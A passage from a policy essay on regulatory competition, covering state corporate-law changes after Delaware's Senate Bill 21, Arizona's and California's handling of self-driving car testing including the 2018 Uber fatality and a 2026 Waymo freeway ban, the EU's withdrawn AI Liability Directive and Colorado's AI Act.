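Texas and Nevada also changed their laws in 2025. Nevada now protects directors and officers from liability unless they commit fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, which Hoggatt and colleagues consider broader protection than either Delaware or Texas gives. Nevada also charges low fees. Texas, which had opened a specialised business court in September 2024, let companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 per cent for anyone suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $100 billion, a 3 per cent minimum is $3 billion of stock, which excludes almost everyone except founders and very large funds. Texas also excluded most e-mails and text messages from the records that shareholders can request.

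Three states loosened their rules in the same year to attract or keep the same companies, much as Cary's 1974 argument would predict. But Texas has little to gain in fees. Its accounts don't list the revenue from incorporations separately, according to Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Fox recalls Roberta Romano's argument that Delaware's dependence on fees reassures companies, because the state would lose revenue if it turned against them. Texas has made no similar commitment to companies, and in November 2026 its voters replaced the three Republican appointees on the appeals court that handles business cases with Democrats and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the business court's judges in 2028.

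Most of the companies that chose Texas did not bring it new offices either. LexBlog's *July reincorporation update* (2026) lists 43 companies that announced moves between jurisdictions in 2026. Sixteen of them planned to move from Delaware to Texas, and 11 of those already had their main office there. ExxonMobil, also based in Texas, gave up the New Jersey charter it had inherited from Standard Oil. Standard Oil was one of the trusts that New Jersey's lenient law attracted in the period Brandeis described.

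### Did the law stop the losses?

Supporters of Senate Bill 21 say it kept companies from leaving Delaware. After the *Rutledge* decision, Meyer said that "SB 21 is working" and pointed to the growing number of companies in the state, Spotlight Delaware reports. Opponents, who call it the "billionaires bill", reply that there was no mass departure because the danger was exaggerated from the start. We would expect few departures under either explanation, so a low number doesn't show which is right, though changes over time are a little more informative.

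| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Large public companies leaving Delaware | 21 in 2024 and 2025 | 12 in the first half of 2026 |
| Delaware's share of larger US stock market flotations | 77% in 2025 | 87% in the first half of 2026 |
| New corporations formed in Delaware | 58,313 in 2024 | 74,716 in 2025 |
| New limited liability companies formed in Delaware | 211,464 in 2024 | 235,393 in 2025 |

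The first two rows come from Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) and the others from the Division of Corporations. Departures of large companies averaged about five per half-year in 2024 and 2025, then more than doubled after the bill had been in force for nine months. Only five large companies moved to Delaware over the whole period. Anderson's *The race for corporate America* (2026) similarly counts 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by mid-2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025. The bill didn't end the departures, though there might have been more without it.

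Initial public offerings (IPOs) are better evidence for the supporters, because a company choosing where to be incorporated when it goes public has no moving costs. Delaware's share of large IPOs recovered in the same half-year as the *Rutledge* decision. But so few large companies go public in six months that a handful can change the percentage a lot, and the largest by far, SpaceX, was incorporated in Texas.

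The growth in new companies is harder to credit to the bill. Dunshee (2026) discusses a study that found corporate formations rose significantly in Delaware in 2025, and in no other state, but reached no firm conclusion about why. New limited liability companies also increased by 11 per cent, although the bill amended only the law on corporations, so something else was probably contributing.

The departures have cost Delaware very little. The state caps a company's annual payment at $250,000, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), so losing 33 large companies costs it at most $8.25 million a year, about 0.4 per cent of its revenue from business entities. Headlines about the trillions of dollars these companies are worth therefore exaggerate the state's loss. Revenue has been flat since 2023, which Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called "totally unprecedented" when stock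 markets were so strong. Departures on this scale can explain little of that stagnation.

Legislators may still have had a reason to act on an unlikely threat. If they saw a 5 per cent chance of losing half the revenue, the expected loss was about $50 million a year, six times the most the state could have lost from the 33 departures. Shareholders, most of them outside Delaware, would bear the cost of preventing that loss. There is no comparable estimate of what those shareholders have lost under the new rules, partly because a bad deal that nobody can challenge leaves little trace in court records.

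Investors have also stopped some companies from moving. Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, in *The State of US Reincorporations*, report that four proposals to move failed in the second half of 2025, all of them to Nevada. In 2026 the aircraft company Archer won about 81 per cent of the votes cast on a move to Texas but fell short of the required majority of all shares. Cooley's *Choosing Your Corporate Home* notes that large investors and the firms that advise them have often opposed such moves. This supports Winter's and Romano's reply to Cary, at least for companies with many owners. But according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, most of the companies seeking to move have been technology companies led by their founders or with a controlling shareholder. Coinbase moved to Texas with only its controlling shareholder's written consent. Other investors therefore have the least say at companies with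 a controlling shareholder, even though that is where they most need protection from the person in control.

### Why an injured stranger is in a different position

Shareholders accept a company's state of incorporation when they buy its stock, although Senate Bill 21 also changed the rules for people who had bought their shares years earlier. But someone falsely accused of a crime in an AI model's output has made no agreement with the developer.

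Under the place-of-harm rule, a developer can't reincorporate to reduce what it owes a person it has harmed. Senate Bill 21 limits only what shareholders can claim from directors, officers and controlling shareholders.

Corporate law can still affect public safety indirectly. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders used internal records to sue the directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Investors in a Delaware AI developer could bring a similar suit if its directors ignored a known danger, but those investors would now have to rely largely on board minutes and papers given to the directors.

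## Self-driving cars in Arizona and California

Moving self-driving car tests from a strict state to a lenient one is harder than reincorporating but much easier than moving a factory. In 2015, Arizona set out to attract companies that run these tests, and its governor openly presented California's stricter rules as a reason to come.

### How Arizona courted Uber

Doug Ducey, a Republican and former business executive, became governor of Arizona in January 2015. That August he signed an executive order supporting tests of self-driving cars, which he said was about "innovation, economic growth, and most importantly, public safety", according to the public broadcaster GBH. That day he also held a press conference with the ride-hailing company Uber about its $25,000 gift to the University of Arizona for research on lidar, the laser sensors the cars use. Phoenix New Times' *Ducey's Drive-By*,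 a very critical account from April 2018, adds that he had earlier fired an official who planned to enforce taxi rules against Uber's drivers.

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a California testing permit. Permit holders had to report each year how often a human had taken control of the car. Uber refused to apply, and California revoked the registrations of its 16 test cars. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, announced that Arizona welcomed Uber "with open arms and wide open roads", and complained that California was holding back new technology with "more bureaucracy and more regulation". The state's transportation department said Arizona was ideal for testing partly because there were "no special permits or licensing required".

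A self-driving car with a backup driver had to obey Arizona's ordinary traffic laws and little else. Ducey had set up an oversight committee, but Phoenix New Times found that it had done almost nothing. On 1 March 2018 he issued a second order, which covered cars with nobody at the wheel. It required companies to register these cars and affirm that the cars would stop safely if the self-driving system failed. Uber's cars had backup drivers, so the new order didn't apply to them.

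California's rules don't fully explain why Uber went to Arizona, because Uber had told Ducey's office in August 2016, four months before the dispute, that it would start testing on Arizona's roads that weekend. Uber also gave in to California and got a permit in March 2017, and a year later it was testing in San Francisco again (Korosec, 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*). By then, several other companies were testing around Phoenix, including Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Ducey's rules probably helped attract them, but Phoenix also has dry weather and wide, straight streets.

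### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

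The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it was too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The system relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on a phone. Vasquez looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

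The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. It could review video of its backup drivers but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB's two further factors were that Herzberg, whose blood contained drugs that can impair judgment, was crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen testing sufficiently.

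Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona, calling the death "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies put public safety first. Uber had already stopped testing in every city. Waymo and the other companies could continue. In November 2019 the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no process to review the safety of tests before they began.

### Who bore the liability

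Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. Relatives also sued the state and the city of Tempe, but no court appears to have held either liable. Arizona law gives public bodies immunity for fundamental policy decisions, which probably include inviting an industry into the state.

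Because Uber settled with the family, no court decided whether it had been negligent, and later victims of self-driving cars gained no precedent. The family settled long before the NTSB published its findings, but they couldn't have used the report in court because federal law bars NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages.

Uber avoided California's permits for a while by moving its cars to Arizona, where Ducey had relaxed the rules on testing. But he hadn't reduced what Uber would owe if it hurt someone. Under the place-of-harm rule, Arizona's ordinary injury law governed Herzberg's death even though Uber's headquarters were in San Francisco.

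### Would stricter rules have saved her?

Ducey's spokesman, Daniel Scarpinato, told Phoenix New Times that none of California's requirements would have helped Herzberg. He had an interest in saying so, but he may have been right. California also allowed tests with a single backup driver, and Uber held a California permit at the time, so it could have run the same car and software in San Francisco with an equally distracted driver.

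California's annual reports might have drawn attention to Uber's weaknesses. Waymo reported that in 2016 its cars averaged 5,128 miles for each time a human had to take over. A British research firm put the figure for Uber's cars at about one mile, though Uber said it counted takeovers differently. But California set no minimum, so a low figure alone wouldn't have taken Uber's cars off the road.

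The NTSB recommended a stricter system than California's, in which companies would have to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive backup drivers and experts would review it before the state issued a permit. Those experts might well have insisted on a second person in the car. But Uber already had a camera pointed at Vasquez and seldom checked the footage, so it might have neglected a written plan too. If Arizona had been too demanding, Uber could have done more of its testing in Pittsburgh, which had few rules, and exposed someone there to the same danger. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, according to DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West*.

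One death was too little evidence to tell how dangerous self-driving cars were, let alone how much a particular rule would have helped. Clark Miller, a professor at Arizona State University, calculated after the crash that self-driving cars had killed one person in about 10 million miles, compared with one per 100 million for human drivers. But even cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in ten chance of causing at least one death over that distance. A serious review before testing would probably have made the crash less likely, but nobody can show that a review would have prevented it.

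### California kept its permits and its companies

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. To charge passengers, a company also needs approval from the state's utilities commission. Waymo generally reached each stage in Phoenix before it did in California.

| Waymo's progress | Phoenix area | California |
|---|---|---|
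| Tests with nobody at the wheel | 2017 | Permit in October 2018 |
| Driverless rides open to everyone | October 2020 | June 2024, in San Francisco |
| Freeway rides for the public | November 2025 | November 2025 |

Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) gives the dates of the first tests. California's permits may account for some of the delay, but San Francisco's crowded streets are also harder to drive on than suburban Phoenix's. Permission wasn't the main obstacle to freeway rides. The utilities commission approved paid freeway rides around San Francisco and Los Angeles (Axios, *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways*, 2024) about 20 months before Waymo offered them.

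By November 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Waymo expand to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. The state has since tightened its rules. Police can now cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

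California's permit rules do not appear to have been the main reason General Motors gave up on Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, though Cruise is the best example for the view that California drives companies away. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It resumed driving in Phoenix the next year, with people behind the wheel. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis altogether, citing the cost and growing competition. If California's permits had been the main problem, Cruise could have built its business in Arizona or Texas.

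### The 2026 freeway bar on Waymo

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

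On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Waymo had already tried once to stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) summarises a federal recall filing that lists seven such incidents, six in Phoenix in April and one in the Bay Area in May. The software could miss a work zone or prioritise a different hazard, and the car could then drive through at freeway speed. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and resumed the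 rides in late July after updating the software.

After California's November ban, Waymo also paused public freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California has no authority there. Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with California officials to resume freeway rides. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. California's order was thus followed by more caution in Arizona, the more lenient state, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Waymo may have reasoned that an injury on a Phoenix freeway would harm it far more than a few months of slower trips.

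The permit system also let California act when liability would have done little. The cars hadn't injured anyone in the closure, so nobody had an injury claim to bring, but the DMV could still take them off the freeways within six days.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company says its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that the software keeps changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Public freeway rides had been available for only about six months by June 2026, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably on city streets. The cars could be dangerous to road workers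 and still have an excellent average record.

A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). California's stricter rules therefore haven't produced an obvious safety advantage over Arizona. But the cities differ in many ways, and a software fix that Waymo makes to satisfy California can also protect people in Phoenix.

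There is little sign so far that the bar has reduced investment in California. Waymo did not threaten to leave in its public statement, and its cars still operate on the state's city streets. But the bar is only a few weeks old, and a company that decided to build its next depot elsewhere might not say why.

### Did strict rules drive companies out?

Uber left California for about three months, and Waymo grew there under rules that Arizona never imposed. Waymo, Uber and Cruise all tested in both states, so Arizona gained from its leniency without taking the industry away from California. This differs from the two-state example, in which the company settles in one state and the other gets nothing.

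However, California is unusual because Waymo has its headquarters there, close to many of the engineers it wants to hire, and because Los Angeles and San Francisco are very valuable taxi markets. A small state with the same rules might have attracted no self-driving companies. It is also unknown how much more testing California would have had under Arizona's rules.

California's rules also became harder to avoid as the industry grew. A test car can gather data on any suitable road, so in 2016 Uber could move its cars to another state. A company selling rides in Los Angeles, as Waymo now does, would have to give up its customers there to avoid the rules.

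Ducey competed by requiring less of companies before they tested their cars, and neither he nor California offered to limit what companies would owe for injuries. The two states therefore provide no direct evidence on whether tougher liability would drive companies out. AI developers would usually find it even harder to escape such liability by moving than self-driving car companies would. California sued OpenAI over its AI agents five days after barring Waymo from freeways, and a software company can't escape liability for its past conduct by moving to Arizona.

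## The European Union's withdrawn AI liability law

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The Commission argued that this would be good for the AI industry. In February 2025 it announced that it would drop the proposal. On the same day, it launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, and the US vice president attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris.

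Companies couldn't have avoided the directive by moving outside the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) notes that, by default, the law of the place where the harm occurs applies to liability claims.

The Commission argued that uncertainty about liability discouraged companies from adopting AI. In a 2020 survey, 43 per cent of European companies that planned to adopt AI but hadn't yet done so named liability as an obstacle. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, largely because companies would spend less on legal advice and sell in more countries.

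### What the directive would have changed

A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. The withdrawn directive would have covered claims for damage caused negligently or intentionally. It would have made two parts of a claim easier to prove, without making anyone strictly liable or giving companies new duties of care.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, the category that the EU's AI Act uses for sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and health care. If a company refused someone's request for evidence, that person could have asked a court to order its disclosure even before suing, as long as the claim was plausible. The court would have had to protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what was necessary. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken the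 duty in question, unless the defendant could show otherwise.

The directive would also have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The presumption had three conditions:

1. The company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have affected the system's output.
3. The output had caused the harm.

The claimant still had to prove the third point, so the presumption covered only part of the chain from fault to harm. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the link would otherwise have been excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The company could always rebut it, for instance by showing that something else had caused the damage.

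The Commission had deliberately kept these changes modest. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation called strict liability disproportionate, and the Commission postponed the question to a review five years after the directive took effect. It also decided against making companies prove they were not at fault, because the extra liability might "hamper innovation". Concern for the industry had therefore weakened the directive well before anyone proposed withdrawing it.

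### A rejected job applicant

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) mentions AI recruitment services as a case where the directive would help. Suppose a 55-year-old applies for a job at a retailer whose software was trained on records of past hires, nearly all of them under 40. The software gives the applicant a low score, and the retailer's system sends an automatic rejection.

To win damages from the software's developer for negligence, the applicant has to show that the developer was careless with its training data, that this lowered the score, and that the low score was why they didn't get the job. The developer holds most of the evidence on the first two points.

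Without the directive, the applicant's chances depend on the country. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects comments from national governments. France wrote that its judges can already order a company to produce evidence before a trial and can sometimes presume a causal link. Belgium wrote that it has no procedure for gathering evidence at that stage, so a Belgian applicant might have to sue without knowing whether the developer had tested the software for age bias.

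Under the directive, the applicant could have asked a court for the developer's data and test records. If these showed that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality standards, the court would probably have presumed that the bad data had affected the score. If the applicant had already sued and the developer refused to hand over the records, the court would also have presumed that the data fell short of the standards. The applicant would still have had to prove that a better score would have led to a job.

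This could decide whether anyone sues, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the lost job is worth €20,000, a lawsuit costs the applicant €6,000, win or lose. Without the directive, the chances of proving the three points are 50, 50 and 80 per cent, or 20 per cent for all three. The claim is then worth €4,000 on average, less than the lawsuit costs. If the directive had raised the first two chances to 80 and 90 per cent, the applicant would have won about 58 per cent of the time and the claim would have been worth about €11,500.

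The directive would have made less difference to a claim against the retailer. Czechia pointed out that EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof in some cases and asked how the two sets of rules would fit together.

The directive's preamble also created a serious loophole by excluding harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given advice. If a recruiter at the retailer had glanced at the score and clicked "reject", the applicant might have got no help from the directive. Belgium objected that companies could escape liability by having people rubber-stamp the AI's advice. Cristina Frattone, in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), thinks courts might have closed the loophole by following an earlier EU ruling on credit scores.

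### From proposal to withdrawal

Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate, both had to approve the directive. They suspended work on it until they had finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. In September, Parliament's researchers recommended that the EU replace the directive with a broader law on all software, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal.

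Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, still expected it to go ahead. In January 2025 he asked the public for comments and published a timetable running into 2026. That same month, a draft opinion from Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the directive because it overlapped with other laws.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched the €200 billion investment plan on 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that restricting AI would paralyse a very promising technology. He also said that some foreign governments were considering "tightening screws" on American technology companies and that America would not accept it, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). On the evening of 11 February, the Commission published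 its work programme for the year. An annex listed the directive among the proposals the Commission planned to withdraw and gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement".

Parliament and the Council had six months to object. On 20 May the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion calling the directive premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission confirmed its decision in July and formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

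Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in court. The legal affairs committee, which had been responsible for the directive, recommended against doing so by 20 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) for 3 December.

### Why the Commission dropped it

The official reason has the best documentary support. France didn't want the talks to resume, and recalled in its written comments that most member states had expressed major reservations about continuing them on 17 May 2024, nine months before Vance's speech. Belgium thought the rules too complicated for victims and would have preferred to include them in the EU's product liability law. Czechia said it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary when nobody had experience of such cases. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that even governments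 that liked the directive's aims, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, found it too complex.

France and Czechia mostly argued that their own laws already protected victims well enough. Denmark warned that a broad law would press suppliers of low-risk AI to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk systems. None of the governments quoted here said that the directive would drive investors away, though Denmark came closest.

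Disagreement doesn't explain the timing, though. The Commission can leave a stalled proposal pending for years, and Poland, which was chairing the Council's meetings, had expressed interest in continuing. The Commission also seems to have used its stated reason, "no foreseeable agreement", fairly freely. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) that it gave the same reason for withdrawing a proposal on patents that Parliament had already approved.

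Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave Parliament another reason in April 2025, saying that the directive wouldn't have produced uniform rules because member states would have applied it differently (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). But this is true of directives in general, and the Commission had chosen one in 2022 partly for its flexibility. If uniformity was the problem, the Commission could have proposed a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

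The case that American pressure led to the withdrawal rests mainly on its timing. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, report that the Commission added the directive to the withdrawal list in the final version of its work programme. They read this as a gesture of goodwill towards the new US administration and a signal that Europe was open to investment. According to Nannini, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to drop it, which also suggests a late decision.

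Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, noted that von der Leyen and Vance had met at the summit. He asked for the Commission's documents on the withdrawal and, when he didn't get them, said he was suing for them. The Commission has denied that Washington influenced it. If it did want to offer Washington something, the directive was easy to give up because so many European governments already disliked it. In that case, the Commission would have been responding to political pressure, possibly including the threat of trade penalties.

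Officials' statements offer some support for the idea that the EU withdrew the directive for fear of losing investment. According to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*, Virkkunen said the withdrawal was meant to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. In Paris, von der Leyen promised to "cut red tape" shortly before announcing the €200 billion plan (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). However, these statements are about regulation in general and don't show that anyone expected Europe to lose a particular project because of this directive.

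The directive probably wasn't keeping much money away, either. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion before the Commission announced the withdrawal. They may have expected the directive to fail, but the proposal evidently hadn't deterred them. Nannini cites figures of about $67 billion in private AI investment in the United States and $8 billion in Europe for 2023, when the directive was only a draft. And building in Texas instead of France wouldn't have reduced what a developer owed to French victims.

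The most likely explanation is that the governments' opposition made the directive easy to give up, and that the Commission chose that moment because it wanted to impress investors, Washington or both. Wölken's documents might show which mattered more.

Voss put more weight on lobbying. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that large technology companies were "terrified" of being held accountable and that the Commission had caved in to them. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, did welcome the withdrawal. But lobbying can't explain all of the opposition, since several governments complained in detail about how the directive would fit into their courts' procedures.

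### One law or twenty-seven?

Voss also argued that the withdrawal would hurt European businesses. In a LinkedIn post, he accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". The post disappeared within a day, and Nannini assumes that Voss's party leaders pressed him to remove it. In April 2025, Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, told the Commission in a letter that Parliament had given up some safeguards in the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them.

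Nannini argues that without common rules, a company that sells across the EU has to deal with 27 national systems, each with its own rules on evidence and proof. Suppose legal advice on each system costs €20,000, or €540,000 in total. That is about 11 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns €5 million a year, but only about 0.001 per cent for a company that earns €50 billion. Since the largest AI companies are mostly American, dropping a European law in the name of competitiveness could give them an advantage over European start-ups.

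The reasoning about fixed costs is sound, but the directive would have removed only a small part of them. Frattone notes that it dealt with procedure and left the main rules of liability to national law, so companies would still have needed experts in each country. The directive would also have let member states keep rules more generous to claimants. If it had saved a quarter of the cost in the example, the start-up would still have paid €405,000. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, which seems right.

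Some of Nannini's evidence also supports the opposite view. He cites research finding that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reduced companies' profits by about 8 per cent, with slightly larger losses for small firms. Because the GDPR is a single law for the whole EU, its costs show that European rules can be expensive even when they are largely uniform. They are weak evidence of what 27 different sets of rules would cost. Nannini also contrasts Europe with the large, unified home market of American companies, but injury law varies among the fifty US states, and American AI companies have still grown very large.

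He also suggests that foreign companies can enter Europe through the countries with the most favourable liability rules, but the place-of-harm rule makes this much less useful than it sounds.

For the same reason, the withdrawal is unlikely to start a race to the bottom among the 27 member states. Stricter national rules are more plausible. In 2022 the Commission counted five countries, including Italy and Poland, whose AI strategies mentioned plans to clarify liability, and Nannini expects some governments to pass stricter rules after an incident. Companies might then face more liability in some countries than they would have under the directive.

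### What people harmed by AI can still use

The EU kept the stricter of the two liability laws that the Commission proposed together in 2022. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and, for the first time, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but courts can help them in ways similar to those in the withdrawn directive, by ordering disclosure of evidence and applying presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut.

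This law would have been the more obvious target if the Commission had mainly been worried about the cost of liability. But Parliament and the Council had adopted it in 2024, and repealing a law is much harder than withdrawing a draft.

The revised law covers only some kinds of harm, and only harm to private individuals. People can use it if a household robot injures them or a faulty AI program destroys their files. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy, damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so the rejected job applicant can't use it, and neither can someone a chatbot falsely calls a criminal. Both have to rely on national law or on other EU rules, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

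Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after people start using it. A victim who loses on this ground could still sue for negligence under national law, and the withdrawn directive would have helped with that claim.

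The differences between countries may matter less than Voss and Nannini fear. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that national rules don't usually lead to massively different outcomes. Nannini cites the scholar Rimkute, who expects EU law to keep influencing how national judges handle AI claims, especially when a company has broken the AI Act. It would take years of court decisions to find out whether these predictions are right, and few people will want to pay to bring the first cases.

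The AI Act itself gives victims no right to damages. It lets them complain to a regulator and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of a decision. Its duties can still help them in court, because a judge may treat a breach as evidence of negligence. In the example, the most useful duty would be the requirement that developers of recruitment software use suitable training data.

That duty was due to apply from August 2026. Fortune (2025) reported in early November 2025 that the Commission was considering several ways to loosen the Act, though a spokesperson said it had made no formal decision. Later that month the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Its main stated reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply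 weren't ready. It also presented the change as part of its effort to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive.

The Commission is still interested in regulating AI in advance. Virkkunen said in September 2026 that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before their release and was discussing it with the G7 countries, according to Axios (2026). Such tests might catch a dangerous model, but they wouldn't compensate a rejected applicant. While the high-risk duties are on hold, an applicant who sues a developer can't cite a breach of them and has to persuade a national court that the developer was careless under that country's ordinary law.

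## Colorado's repealed AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state. Like the EU's withdrawn directive, it was meant to protect people such as job applicants whom hiring software unfairly rejects. The law required companies to look for such discrimination themselves, whereas the directive would have helped the applicants sue. Two years later, before the state had enforced any of the law, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one.

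### What the 2024 law required

Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important. Developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. Negligence law uses the same standard, but under the bill the state could act without waiting for a victim to sue.

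The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an official summary, lists the Act's requirements. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment (a written study of what a system does and whom it might harm) and check each system every year for discrimination. It had to tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and let them appeal, to a human if technically feasible. Developers had to supply the information for the assessments. A company that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. If a company did all this, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

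Suppose a landlord's screening software approves 60 per cent of white applicants and only 40 per cent of equally qualified Hispanic ones. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot spot the pattern. The landlord's yearly check should have revealed it, and the landlord would then have had to report it.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so the applicant couldn't have sued under it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the enforcement provisions were very weak and the exemption for small businesses was far too broad. He still thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

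### The governor's reservations

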